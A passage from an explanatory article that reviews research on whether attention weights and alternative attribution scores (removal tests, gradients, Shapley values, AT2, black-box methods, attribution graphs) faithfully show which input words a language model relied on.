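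To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights among the words, 100 times per text. In many texts the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. In one negative film review, the model had put a large weight on "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Half of the shuffles changed that probability by less than about 0.006. The clearest exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital records. When the model had detected the disease, shuffling changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in the record are enough to identify it.

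Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. They let the output change by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering, and for many texts they found weights close to the maximum possible distance from the originals. For the film review, the search moved the attention to entirely different words, including "was". They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be mainly responsible for the verdict, so showing either map as the explanation would be misleading.

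The last layer works in log-odds, where a probability of 0.01 is about −4.6. If the BiLSTM has spread the evidence for that prediction across the words, so that the vectors at "waste" and "was" each give −4.6, every weighted average of the two also gives −4.6. Shuffling the weights then leaves the prediction unchanged, so it can't show which word the prediction came from. It also doesn't show that "waste" was unimportant, because the BiLSTM had already processed that word before the weights were shuffled.

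### Zeroing weights until the decision changes

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors entering the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. The method sets a weight to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1 and runs the last layer again. In the bridge passage, zeroing the weight on "1932" would raise the weight on "opened" from 0.230 to 0.612 and on "bridge" from 0.084 to 0.223. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of the vectors would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training.

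This differs from a removal test, which takes the word away before the network can copy anything from it. Here, the vector at "1932" no longer contributes, but the model can still answer correctly if the network has already copied the year into the vector at "opened".

Serrano and Smith tested models that sort texts by topic or review rating into five or ten classes. In one type of model, whose final attention layer weights whole sentences, they compared zeroing the highest weight with zeroing a random one. Zeroing only the highest weight changed the decision in 8 to 12 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, and was much more likely to do so than zeroing the random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, neither change altered the decision. This is probably partly because texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

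The researchers then zeroed attention weights one after another, starting with the largest, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few steps. Ranking by attention usually took fewer steps than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradients, which measure how strongly the decision responds to a small change in each weight. In every model with a network that mixes words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer steps in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models that attend directly to words, the researchers often had to zero a large share of the weights before the decision changed, so the few dark words on an attention map would not have been the whole reason for the decision.

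The amount of mixing between words mattered here too. When Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent network with one that mixes only neighbouring words, decisions changed much sooner. With no mixing, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients or better. Both 2019 studies thus found attention most informative in models where each position mostly represents a single word. In a transformer, this is true only of the earliest layers.

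The method is hard to apply to a model that writes text. A changed decision is informative when there are only ten possible labels, but when the model chooses from a whole vocabulary, almost any edit might replace the top word with a near-synonym, as Serrano and Smith point out. Measuring the fall in log-probability avoids this problem because it needs no threshold.

### The reply to Jain and Wallace

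Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. They mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them. The search found new weights for each text separately, and Jain and Wallace did not show that any trained model would produce them. Many sets of weights can also give the same result, because a film review in the dataset has 179 words on average and the model combines them into a single number.

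The two sides also disagreed about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace wanted the weights to identify one account of the prediction, or a few closely related ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one. If a passage gives the opening year twice, two maps that each highlight a different mention could both be fair explanations.

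In one bAbI example, the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is "Where is Sandra?" Jain and Wallace found different attention weights that changed the output by only 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that in the question-answering examples, the new weights fall on another occurrence of the correct word, which here would be the other "garden". They find this unsurprising, and arithmetically it is. But the two attention maps mean different things to an annotator, because John's location is no evidence of Sandra's. Changing John's location to the kitchen would distinguish them, since a model that takes the place from John's sentence would then answer "kitchen".

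Wiegreffe and Pinter also ran new experiments on the classification tasks. To test whether attention helped, they first trained models whose weights were always equal. They measured performance with F1, which combines how many cases a model finds with how many of its finds are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.964 to 0.960 on world and business news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on posts about baseball and hockey. The drop was larger on diabetes records, from 0.775 to 0.706. Arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", they dropped the news and sports tasks from the later tests.

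Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the weights vary by chance. On short film reviews the weights stayed very similar. On hospital records of patients without diabetes they varied a good deal. A model has no particular place to attend to when a text shows no sign of a disease. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for those records are therefore less striking.

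Their most positive result came from a simple model that processes each word in isolation. They used the BiLSTM's attention weights, held fixed, to set how much each word counted, and trained the rest of the model.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.905 |

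The BiLSTM's weights are clearly not arbitrary, since they help a simple model more than the weights that model learns itself. This shows that the highlighted words are useful for the task, but not that the BiLSTM used them in a given prediction. A doctor's list of telling words might help the simple model just as much.

Researchers have also trained models whose attention maps hid what the models relied on, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same method did not produce different maps for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary models, which nobody has trained to mislead, but it is not a guarantee, because other methods might succeed where this one failed.

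### Why question answering gave different results

Wiegreffe and Pinter left question answering to later work. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues studied it the same year in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), where they altered the weights in three ways. They trained and ran models with equal weights, replaced learned weights with equal ones after training, and shuffled the learned weights. The table gives accuracy with learned weights, followed by the change in percentage points. In the sentence-pair task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

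| Task | Learned weights | Equal in training and use | Equal in use only | Shuffled in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| News topics | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
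| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
| bAbI, three facts | 92.8 | −48.4 | −62.1 | −66.7 |

Text classification models trained with equal attention weights lost a point or less. On bAbI, models trained this way lost 44 to 48 points, and up to 50 with a second design of the attention layer. In translation, equal weights lowered BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation, from 31.3 to 20.9 on one set of image captions, and shuffling the weights lowered it to 1.6.

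Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to what the weights depend on. A text classifier uses the same query vector, learned in training, for every text. A word's score therefore depends only on the vector at that word, and the softmax only rescales the scores. They argue that such a layer works as a gate, which scales each vector according to that vector's content, and that its weights shouldn't count as attention. In question answering, the query comes from the question, so the same word in the same passage can get a large weight for one question and a small one for another.

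The argument explains why we can learn little about question answering from results on text classifiers. But the large losses have a simpler cause, so they are weaker evidence that attention maps explain answers. In these models, the last layer receives only the weighted average of the passage vectors, so the question can influence the answer only through the weights. When the weights are equal, the question has no effect on the answer. If the passage is about John and Sandra, the model can't tell which of them the question is about and can only guess.

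The sentence-pair results fit this reading closely. In this task, the weights apply to the first sentence, and the second serves as the question. With equal weights, accuracy falls from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent, almost exactly what guessing among three labels would give. The experiment shows that the model needs the information in the weights, but not that the answer came from the word with the largest weight. On the same bAbI tasks, Jain and Wallace found low correlations, from 0.11 to 0.31, between the weights and the effect of removing words.

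In a test closer to the annotator's question, Vashishth and colleagues zeroed the largest attention weight and compared the effect with zeroing a random one, as Serrano and Smith had done. In classification the difference was small, even when the largest weight was much larger than the random one. In question answering, sentence-pair tasks and translation, zeroing the largest weight changed the output substantially more. So in these older models, the darkest position on an attention map of a question-answering item usually mattered to the output.

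A transformer doesn't depend on one set of weights in this way. In the bridge example, information from the question can reach the answer through dozens of heads in every layer, and also through the vectors at the question's own tokens. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in progressively more layers of BERT and a translation transformer, and performance fell substantially on every kind of task, including classification. This shows that attention as a whole is essential to a transformer, but not whether any one map, or an average over heads, shows which words mattered.

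### Raising attention in generative models

Large attention weights can have little effect in transformers too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes early experiments that switched off individual heads. Heads that put large weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads that attended to rare words had lower average weights but were essential for unusual inputs.

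In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, published in July 2026, Dangal and Shakya increased models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation marks and checked whether the models got better at using context. Some researchers believe these tokens help a model carry information across a sentence. The method adds a constant to each such token's score before the softmax, in every head and layer.

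At the strongest setting the constant is 2, which multiplies the token's term in the softmax by *e*², or 7.4. In the first bridge table, this would raise "The" and "in" from 0.031 to 0.164 each and lower "1932" from 0.62 to 0.45. Dangal and Shakya measured a much smaller rise in real models, at 16 to 24 per cent of the original attention, so the experiment tests a fairly mild shift.

| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of the added attention |
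|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.12 billion | 10 | No significant gain; 0.33 points at best |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant gain |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | From +2.82 to −1.53 points depending on distance; about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Harm of up to 5.03 points |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and has little influence on it. They suggest that function words help through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. To support this, they inserted commas at likely clause boundaries, which gives the model new vectors. At a distance of 80 tokens, this reduced GPT-2's probability for the target word by 0.007, while inserting random words reduced it by 0.029. They also put the random words in random places, so the difference could come from the type of token, its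 position, or both.

All four models in the study are small by current standards, and the two LLaMA models had only two seeds each, so the harm in the larger one may not be real. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, while many of the disappointing results are for tokens 40 to 90 positions back. Function words are also a special case. Extra attention to "in" may be useless because the word carries little information, and that doesn't show whether the model needs its attention to "1932".

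Dangal and Shakya's second experiment supports their conclusion less well than they believe. They hid a fact among three similar ones and counted how often the model ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by chance. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5 per cent. They also measured average attention at that distance, and compared with five tokens back it had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B and by 90 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The model that kept more of its attention therefore did better, although Dangal and Shakya present the result as the opposite of what attention would predict. Their stronger evidence is that both models improved as the fact moved further away, even though attention kept falling. That evidence is also uncertain, because moving the fact changed the spacing between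 it and the other three.

The intervention is a reason to be cautious about treating an average over all heads as a measure of influence. It doesn't show that attention maps of question-answering items are wrong. A removal test on the items themselves would be better evidence of whether the maps are wrong.

### Inputs the model never met in training

Removal tests can exaggerate the importance of words whose absence breaks the sentence. Without its year, the bridge passage reads "The bridge opened in", and a model has seen few complete passages that end like that. Part of the fall in probability may therefore come from the odd text instead of the missing information.

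In experiments by Vashishth and colleagues on long film reviews, using equal weights lowered the score by 0.8 points when the model had trained with them and by 6.3 points when it hadn't. The last layer received the same kind of average in both cases, so most of the larger drop probably came from the model's unfamiliarity with equal weights. Testing only the model that hadn't trained with them would have made the attention weights seem much more important than they are.

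One way to make the damage gentler is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities set by the importance scores, instead of always deleting the top few. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes two versions of this method. In the first, a token with a score of 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of staying, and if it isn't kept, the program replaces its vector with zeros. If the scores are good, this should preserve the output. In the second, the token has a 60 per cent chance of being removed, and good scores should lead to a large change in the output.

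Huang and Chan found that this test favours scores that are large on average. The expected number of tokens kept is the sum of the scores, and raw attention weights sum to 1. In a 500-token passage, the first version would therefore keep one token on average, however well the weights rank the words. A method with an average score of 0.3 would keep 150 tokens and look far better. Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method has the same expected number of tokens kept. For the five words of the bridge passage, taking square roots would raise the expected number from 1.0 to 1.9 without changing the ranking.

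They also distinguish two ways of running the model after the removal. The model can recompute its attention, in which case heads that attended to "1932" may attend to other words instead, or the experimenter can hold the weights at their original values. Recomputed attention tests whether the model could have given this answer without the word, which is what most annotators want to know. Fixed attention shows how much the vector at that position contributed in the original run. A word whose information is also available elsewhere can score low with recomputed attention and high with fixed attention, so a report of a removal test should name the version used.

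Random removal still produces unfamiliar inputs, because an ordinary model isn't trained on inputs with a vector of zeros in place of a word. Substituting a different word can produce a normal passage, such as "The bridge opened in 1947", but it also changes what the test measures. The probability of "1932" now falls partly because the passage supports a rival answer, so the drop can be larger than missing information alone would cause.

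In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, an August 2026 paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues propose changing the training instead of the test. They argue that a removal score is valid only if the model has trained on inputs with missing words. To train their model, Steerling-8B, they pick a random rate between 0 and 1 for each block of text, replace that share of the tokens with a mask, and have the model predict the originals. The mask comes to mean "no information here", so replacing "1932" with a mask gives the model a kind of input it has seen throughout training.

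This resolves the objection for models trained in this way, with some loss of performance. Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average of comparable open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The result doesn't help with the many models trained only to predict the next word. However, Madsen and colleagues cite earlier work that added masking during fine-tuning, which takes much less computing power than training a new model.

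Even when removing words is a valid test, a set of scores still has to pass it. Steerling-8B's program computes the importance scores it displays for input words by moving each word's vector from the mask to the real word in small steps and adding up the gradients along the way, rather than by masking one word at a time. Training covered both ends of that path but not the blends in between. The paper's four interpretability measures concern the model's internal concepts, and none tests whether masking the highest-scoring words changes the output most.

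## Choosing another score when attention fails the test

If attention weights fail a removal test, a display can colour each word by its removal result instead. This takes five extra runs of the model for the five-word bridge passage, but 2,000 runs per answer for a passage of 2,000 tokens, so researchers have looked for scores that need less computation and rank the words in nearly the same order. Other scores measure something different from a removal test, and readers can't see the difference if the legend labels them all "importance".

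### Gradients

Gradient scores reflect how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each token's vector. A program computes them by running the model forwards and then backwards, which covers every token at once but requires access to the parameters and a lot of memory. The gradient for one token has as many entries as the token's vector, so the program has to reduce it to one number. *Quantifying the Overlap* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer, 2025) uses the gradient's length as a vector, while *Learning to Attribute with Attention* adds up the absolute values of its entries. Both methods discard the sign, so a darkly shaded word may have pushed the model towards its answer or away from it.

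Tiny changes can be a poor guide to large ones. If the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.999, a slight change to that word's vector in the passage barely lowers it, and the gradient is close to zero. Removing the word might still change the answer. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of text, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real text:

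$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of token *i*, $x'_i$ is its baseline vector and *F* is the model's output. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the real text and the output for the baseline. If the probability of "1932" is 0.05 for the baseline and 0.90 for the real text, the scores add up to 0.85. A program approximates the integral in steps. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, use 20 steps, so a map takes about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

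Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. Walker and Ewetz use the vector of the token that ends a text. A tutorial for Captum, a software library for computing such scores, replaces each word with a padding token but leaves BERT's special tokens in place. A special token that is the same in the baseline and the text always gets a score of zero. This keeps attention sinks at those tokens out of the importance map, but only because of the baseline the researcher chose.

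The tutorial also compares raw attention weights with gradient-based scores for those weights as BERT answers the question "What is important to us?" Raw attention falls mostly on the separator token and along the diagonal, where each position attends to itself. The gradient-based scores highlight links between words, and the tutorial describes them as more meaningful, which is a judgement about plausibility.

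Gradient methods have done less well in tests of faithfulness. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that integrated gradients and attention-based methods often had low or negative faithfulness scores. However, its tests remove tokens at random, with probabilities based on their importance scores, and Huang and Chan found that such tests favour methods whose importance scores are large on average. The ranking of methods may therefore partly reflect the size of their scores.

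### Shapley values and repeated facts

Removing one word at a time misses a fact that the passage repeats, such as the year in the bridge passage that mentions 1932 twice. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by averaging a word's effect over the different sets of other words that might be present. If the other mention is present, adding this one raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.90. If the other is absent, adding this one raises it from 0.05 to 0.88. Each mention therefore gets

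$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.90 - 0.88) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.88 - 0.05) = 0.425$$

and together they account for the whole difference of 0.85. Both mentions are now dark on the map, which is what most annotators would expect. But an annotator who reads 0.425 as the effect of deleting one mention will be wrong, because that effect is only 0.02.

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of words, which takes 32 runs for five words and over a million for 20. Programs therefore approximate the result. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replace most of the runs with a search through a precomputed store of context tokens. They report 11 to 23 per cent better accuracy than earlier methods at finding the source of a particular word, such as a year or a name.

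Models that sample their answers can also respond differently to the same subset of words in two runs, and then the scores no longer add up to the total. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), storing and reusing the answer for each subset makes the scores add up again, while averaging several answers per subset makes them more stable but doesn't fix the total. A stored answer can still be unusual for the model, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation before showing the map to anyone.

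When approximate removal effects are enough, removing random sets of parts takes fewer runs than removing each part in turn. *ContextCite* removes a random set of parts in each run, records the probability of the answer, and fits a linear model with one coefficient per part. The fitting procedure pushes most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that an answer usually depends on a few parts, so there can be fewer runs than parts. The coefficients apply only to that answer, and the next answer needs a new set of runs. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are enough to approximate the effect of removing each part alone, for all parts at once, if the model's output is stable in a defined sense.

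### Learning how much each head should count

AT2, the method introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, does the removals in advance. It assumes that some attention heads are a good guide to what the model relies on and others are not, and that the same heads stay useful from one text to the next. The method gives each head a coefficient, learned from removals on a set of training texts, and then scores new texts from their attention weights alone. The score of part *i* of the input is

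$$s_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(i), \qquad a_{lh}(i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j=1}^{|Y|}\sum_{t\in i} w^{lh}_{j,t}$$

where $w^{lh}_{j,t}$ is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to token *t* while the model generates the *j*-th token of the answer *Y*. The program adds up the weights within the part, averages them over the answer's tokens, and multiplies each head's result by its coefficient $\theta_{lh}$.

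Suppose one head gives "The" a weight of 0.40 and "1932" a weight of 0.02, and another head gives them 0.02 and 0.30. Plain averaging gives "The" 0.21 and "1932" 0.16, so the map shades the wrong word darkest. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 0.1 and 2 for these heads, "The" gets 0.08 and "1932" gets 0.60.

To learn the coefficients, the program hides each token of a training text with probability one half and records how likely the model still is to give its original answer. It does this 32 times for each of 2,000 texts, for 64,000 runs in total. The coefficients start out equal, as in plain averaging, and the program adjusts them so that the total score of the visible tokens correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

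Correlation ignores scale, so AT2 scores can rank the words of a passage but don't predict how far the probability would fall. A score of 0.60 in one item and 0.30 in another doesn't mean the first word mattered twice as much. A word's score can also be negative, because the coefficients can be negative.

### The linear datamodeling score

To evaluate AT2, the researchers used the top-k drop and the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which also tests whether a method's scores are right for groups of words outside the top few. The experimenter removes random groups of words and, each time, adds up the scores of the words that remain. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities that the model gives to its original answer:

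$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{p_1,\dots,p_m\},\{\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_m\}\big), \qquad \hat p_j = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{kept}_j} s_i$$

The table applies it to the attention weights from the first bridge table. "The" and "in" always stay in the passage, and the sums exclude them. The probabilities are invented.

| Words kept | Sum of attention weights | Probability of "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| opened, 1932 | 0.854 | 0.87 |
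| 1932 | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| bridge, opened | 0.314 | 0.05 |
| bridge | 0.084 | 0.06 |

The sums put the last two rows in the wrong order, which gives an LDS of 0.8. Those rows differ by only 0.01 in probability, which no annotator would care about, but a rank correlation penalizes the mistake as much as a swap between 0.80 and 0.06. Researchers average the score over many texts, and it is best read together with the top-k drop.

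### The football question

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* illustrates the differences between heads with a report of an American football game. The question is "How many yards was Neil Rackers' shortest field goal?" The report mentions Rackers' field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards among touchdowns of 8, 55, 11, 2, 12 and 28 yards. The model, Phi-3.5-mini, correctly answers 21 yards and then adds a sentence listing all three field goal distances.

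For that added sentence, head 4 in layer 19 gives large weights to "27", "21" and "25" in the report. Head 22 in layer 6 and head 10 in layer 25 give large weights to words that seem unrelated to the sentence. The maps show each head's weights divided by their maximum, so every head appears to give at least one token a large weight. An annotator who saw only the map for layer 25 might conclude that the model had answered by luck.

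AT2's combined map also marks words related to the field goals, and so does a map based on 256 removals for this answer alone. Plain averaging over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. The AT2 map shows which distances the model used when it listed them. To see how the model worked out that 21 was the smallest, an annotator would need scores for the first sentence of the answer instead.

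### How well AT2 works

The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news summaries and three question-answering datasets, using 400 texts from each. AT2 consistently had a higher LDS and a larger top-5 drop than plain averaging and a gradient method. It did about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each answer. Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini, so an average that works for one model may not work for another.

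Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learned from single tokens also gave good scores for whole sentences. The largest coefficients were in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so there is no simple rule for which layer to display.

Once trained, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one model run. Removing parts of the input separately for each answer takes at least 32 runs for similar quality, so AT2 needs about 2,000 answers to make up for its 64,000 training runs. Unless someone has already trained AT2 for the model, an annotation study with a few hundred items uses less compute by removing parts directly, which also avoids any error from the learned coefficients.

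In a more practical test, the researchers took questions that require two passages among many irrelevant ones and used the scores to choose which passages to keep. Dropping the low-scoring passages and asking again improved the answers, and AT2's scores helped more than scores from plain averaging or from 32 removals. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the LDS or the top-k drop. However, a method that picked the relevant passages would also do well, regardless of which passages the model had used.

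AT2 can't fully capture interactions between words because it adds up separate scores. Attention also contributes to all of the model's candidate answers. If the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.5 and "1947" a probability of 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, and the map will mix the two even though the model printed only one.

### Facts the model already knows

AT2 is trained on removals, and the LDS and the top-k drop also rely on removals, so AT2's good results show that it approximates removal with little compute. They can't show whether removal measures what the annotator wants to know. If the model can give the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened without the passage, deleting "1932" may hardly change the answer. The word then gets a low score even though it is the passage's only evidence for the answer.

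Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned models on documents and compared the rankings of context passages before and after. They used a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. For Llama 3 8B, the overlap was between 0.36 and 0.43 for the four methods they tested, including *ContextCite* and *TokenShapley*. Random variation in the scores may explain part of the difference between the rankings. They also found that you can't tell from the size of a score whether the information came from the passage or from training.

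They call the low scores unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. A low score is correct if the annotator is asking whether the model needed the passage, but it is harmful if the annotator wants to check the answer against its source, because the display leaves the relevant sentence unhighlighted. A legend should therefore describe a removal score as the effect of deleting the word, not as support for the answer.

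### Models with closed internals

Companies that sell access to a model may not even provide the probabilities that a simple removal test needs. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. The researchers could get probabilities for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, but not for the Claude and GPT-5 families. Eleven models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

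For the typical pair of models, one model's removal effects explained 45 per cent of the variation in the other's, and 17 per cent for single words. Closely related models agreed much better, with 83 per cent for two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but annotators can learn little about a closed model from a map of words made with an unrelated open one.

Average attention was very similar across open models, with 90 per cent of the variation shared, yet one model's attention typically explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in another's removal effects. The second figure probably makes attention look worse than it is, because removal effects can be negative and attention weights can't. A sentence that strongly favours "no" therefore lowers the figure even when the model attends to it heavily. Still, agreement between two models' attention maps is no evidence that either map shows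 what mattered.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a method that needs only the text of the model's answers and a separate program that turns text into vectors. The method replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours in meaning and has the model answer both versions of the prompt many times. It then compares the differences between the two sets of answers with those within each set. This separates the effect of the replacement from chance variation between answers, and gives each word an effect size and a p-value. With three neighbours per word and 20 answers per version, a 100-word prompt would require about 6,000 answers.

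The method suits audits well. In one example, answers to a request for legal advice changed with the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. But the method measures sensitivity to small changes of wording, which can differ from reliance on a word. Replacing "1932" with "1931" introduces a competing answer. If "opened" is replaced with a synonym, nothing changes, even if the model relies on the verb.

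In a medical example, Rauba and colleagues highlight the five words with the largest effects, but none of these effects is statistically significant. They read this as a sign that the model is stable, but the sample could also have been too small to detect an effect. Either way, an annotator would see five coloured words with no demonstrated effect. In longer prompts, some words would be flagged by chance, about five if 100 words were tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

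Rauba and colleagues also compared word rankings across seven models. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. They attribute these low correlations to real differences between models, which fits the results of Chlenski and colleagues, but the correlations also fluctuated when few answers were sampled.

*VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that needs much less compute and works with any model, because it doesn't run the model. It looks up a fixed 50-number vector for each word of the prompt in GloVe, an older table of word meanings, and adds the vectors together. It then removes one word from the sum and measures the change in direction, the change in length and a third quantity computed entry by entry. It multiplies the three to get the word's score.

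Ahmed and colleagues' method adds fixed vectors without using the model, so two models that give opposite answers to a prompt get the same map. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" also get the same map. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores context and interactions between words, but they still present its scores as contributions to a model's predictions. The method can't measure those contributions without using the model, and the paper reports no test of faithfulness.

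Even VISTA's worked example doesn't follow from its formulas. For a seven-word prompt, the seven sums that each leave out one word must add up to six times the full sum. But according to the published scores, five of them point away from the full sum and the other two are at most 1.4 times as long as it, so they can't add up to six times the full sum. VISTA may be useful for finding content words in a prompt, but its maps shouldn't be labeled as showing what a model relied on.

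### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer can depend on the passage indirectly, through the reasoning steps. Suppose the passage reads "The bridge opened in 1932. It closed in 1950", and the question is how long the bridge was open. The model restates the opening year, then the closing year, and concludes "18 years". Scores for only the concluding sentence may fall mostly on the two restatements. A display that shades only the passage omits those scores and could leave the opening year unshaded.

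Walker and Ewetz keep them in an *attribution graph*, which has a node for each sentence of the prompt and each sentence the model wrote. An arrow from one sentence to a later one has a weight that says how much the earlier sentence influenced the later one. The weights come from any ordinary method, such as removal or integrated gradients. The program sets negative values to zero and rescales the arrows into each sentence to sum to 1. If *A* is the table of these weights, the total influence is

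$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $A^2$ covers paths through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ paths through two, and so on. This resembles attention rollout, but it follows sentences through the text instead of vectors through the layers.

In the example, suppose the conclusion's direct scores are 0.4 for each restatement, 0 for the first sentence of the passage and 0.2 for the second. Suppose also that each restatement depends only on the sentence it repeats. The graph then gives 0.4 to the first sentence and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 to the second, so the opening year reappears on the map.

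Walker and Ewetz tested this on arithmetic word problems padded with irrelevant sentences. They measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the score. With removal scores, the graph raised this proportion from 0.24 to 0.42 for the smallest model, Llama 3B, and from 0.23 to 0.43 for Qwen 8B. With integrated gradients, the change was small, and slightly negative for two of the four models. The highest proportion was 0.64, so even the best maps gave more than a third of the necessary sentences too little or too much of the score. The graph did better in all 80 comparisons based on removing sentences, though sometimes by as little as 0.001.

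The rescaling can mislead annotators. Because the weights of the arrows into each sentence always sum to 1, the prompt receives all the credit even if the model recalled the year from training. Setting negative values to zero also hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal computation. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses the term *attribution graph* differently, for a graph of the model's internals in which each node is a token's vector at one layer.

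### Scores for the words of the answer

MARS, the uncertainty method by Bakman and colleagues, scores the answer instead of the passage. A second model estimates each token's share of the meaning, *u*, by masking phrases. In an answer of *L* tokens, the token's weight is then

$$w = \frac{1}{2L} + \frac{u}{2}$$

Take the question "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" and the answer "Mars is the Red Planet", with each word as one token, so that *L* is 5. If *u* is 0.8 for "Mars" and 0.05 for each other word, the weights are

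$$w_{\text{Mars}} = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.125$$

and they sum to 1. The equal share of 0.1 ensures that no word drops out of the uncertainty estimate entirely. It also means that a map of *w* shades "the" a quarter as strongly as "Mars", although its importance *u* is only a sixteenth as large.

The values of *u* exaggerate small differences. The method divides the second model's estimates by 0.01 and applies a softmax before making the values sum to 1. If each word is its own phrase, a ratio of 16 to 1 between "Mars" and "the" corresponds to a difference of only 0.028 in the second model's estimates, which range from 0 to 1. A dark "Mars" beside a pale "Red" may therefore reflect nearly equal estimates for the two words.

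With these weights, Llama2-7b's confidence better separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.70 to 0.75. On medical questions, a model trained for medicine improved only from 0.624 to 0.629. Neither result shows what the answering model relied on, because "Mars" has a weight of 0.5 whether it came from a passage, training or a lucky guess.

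### Matching the score to the question

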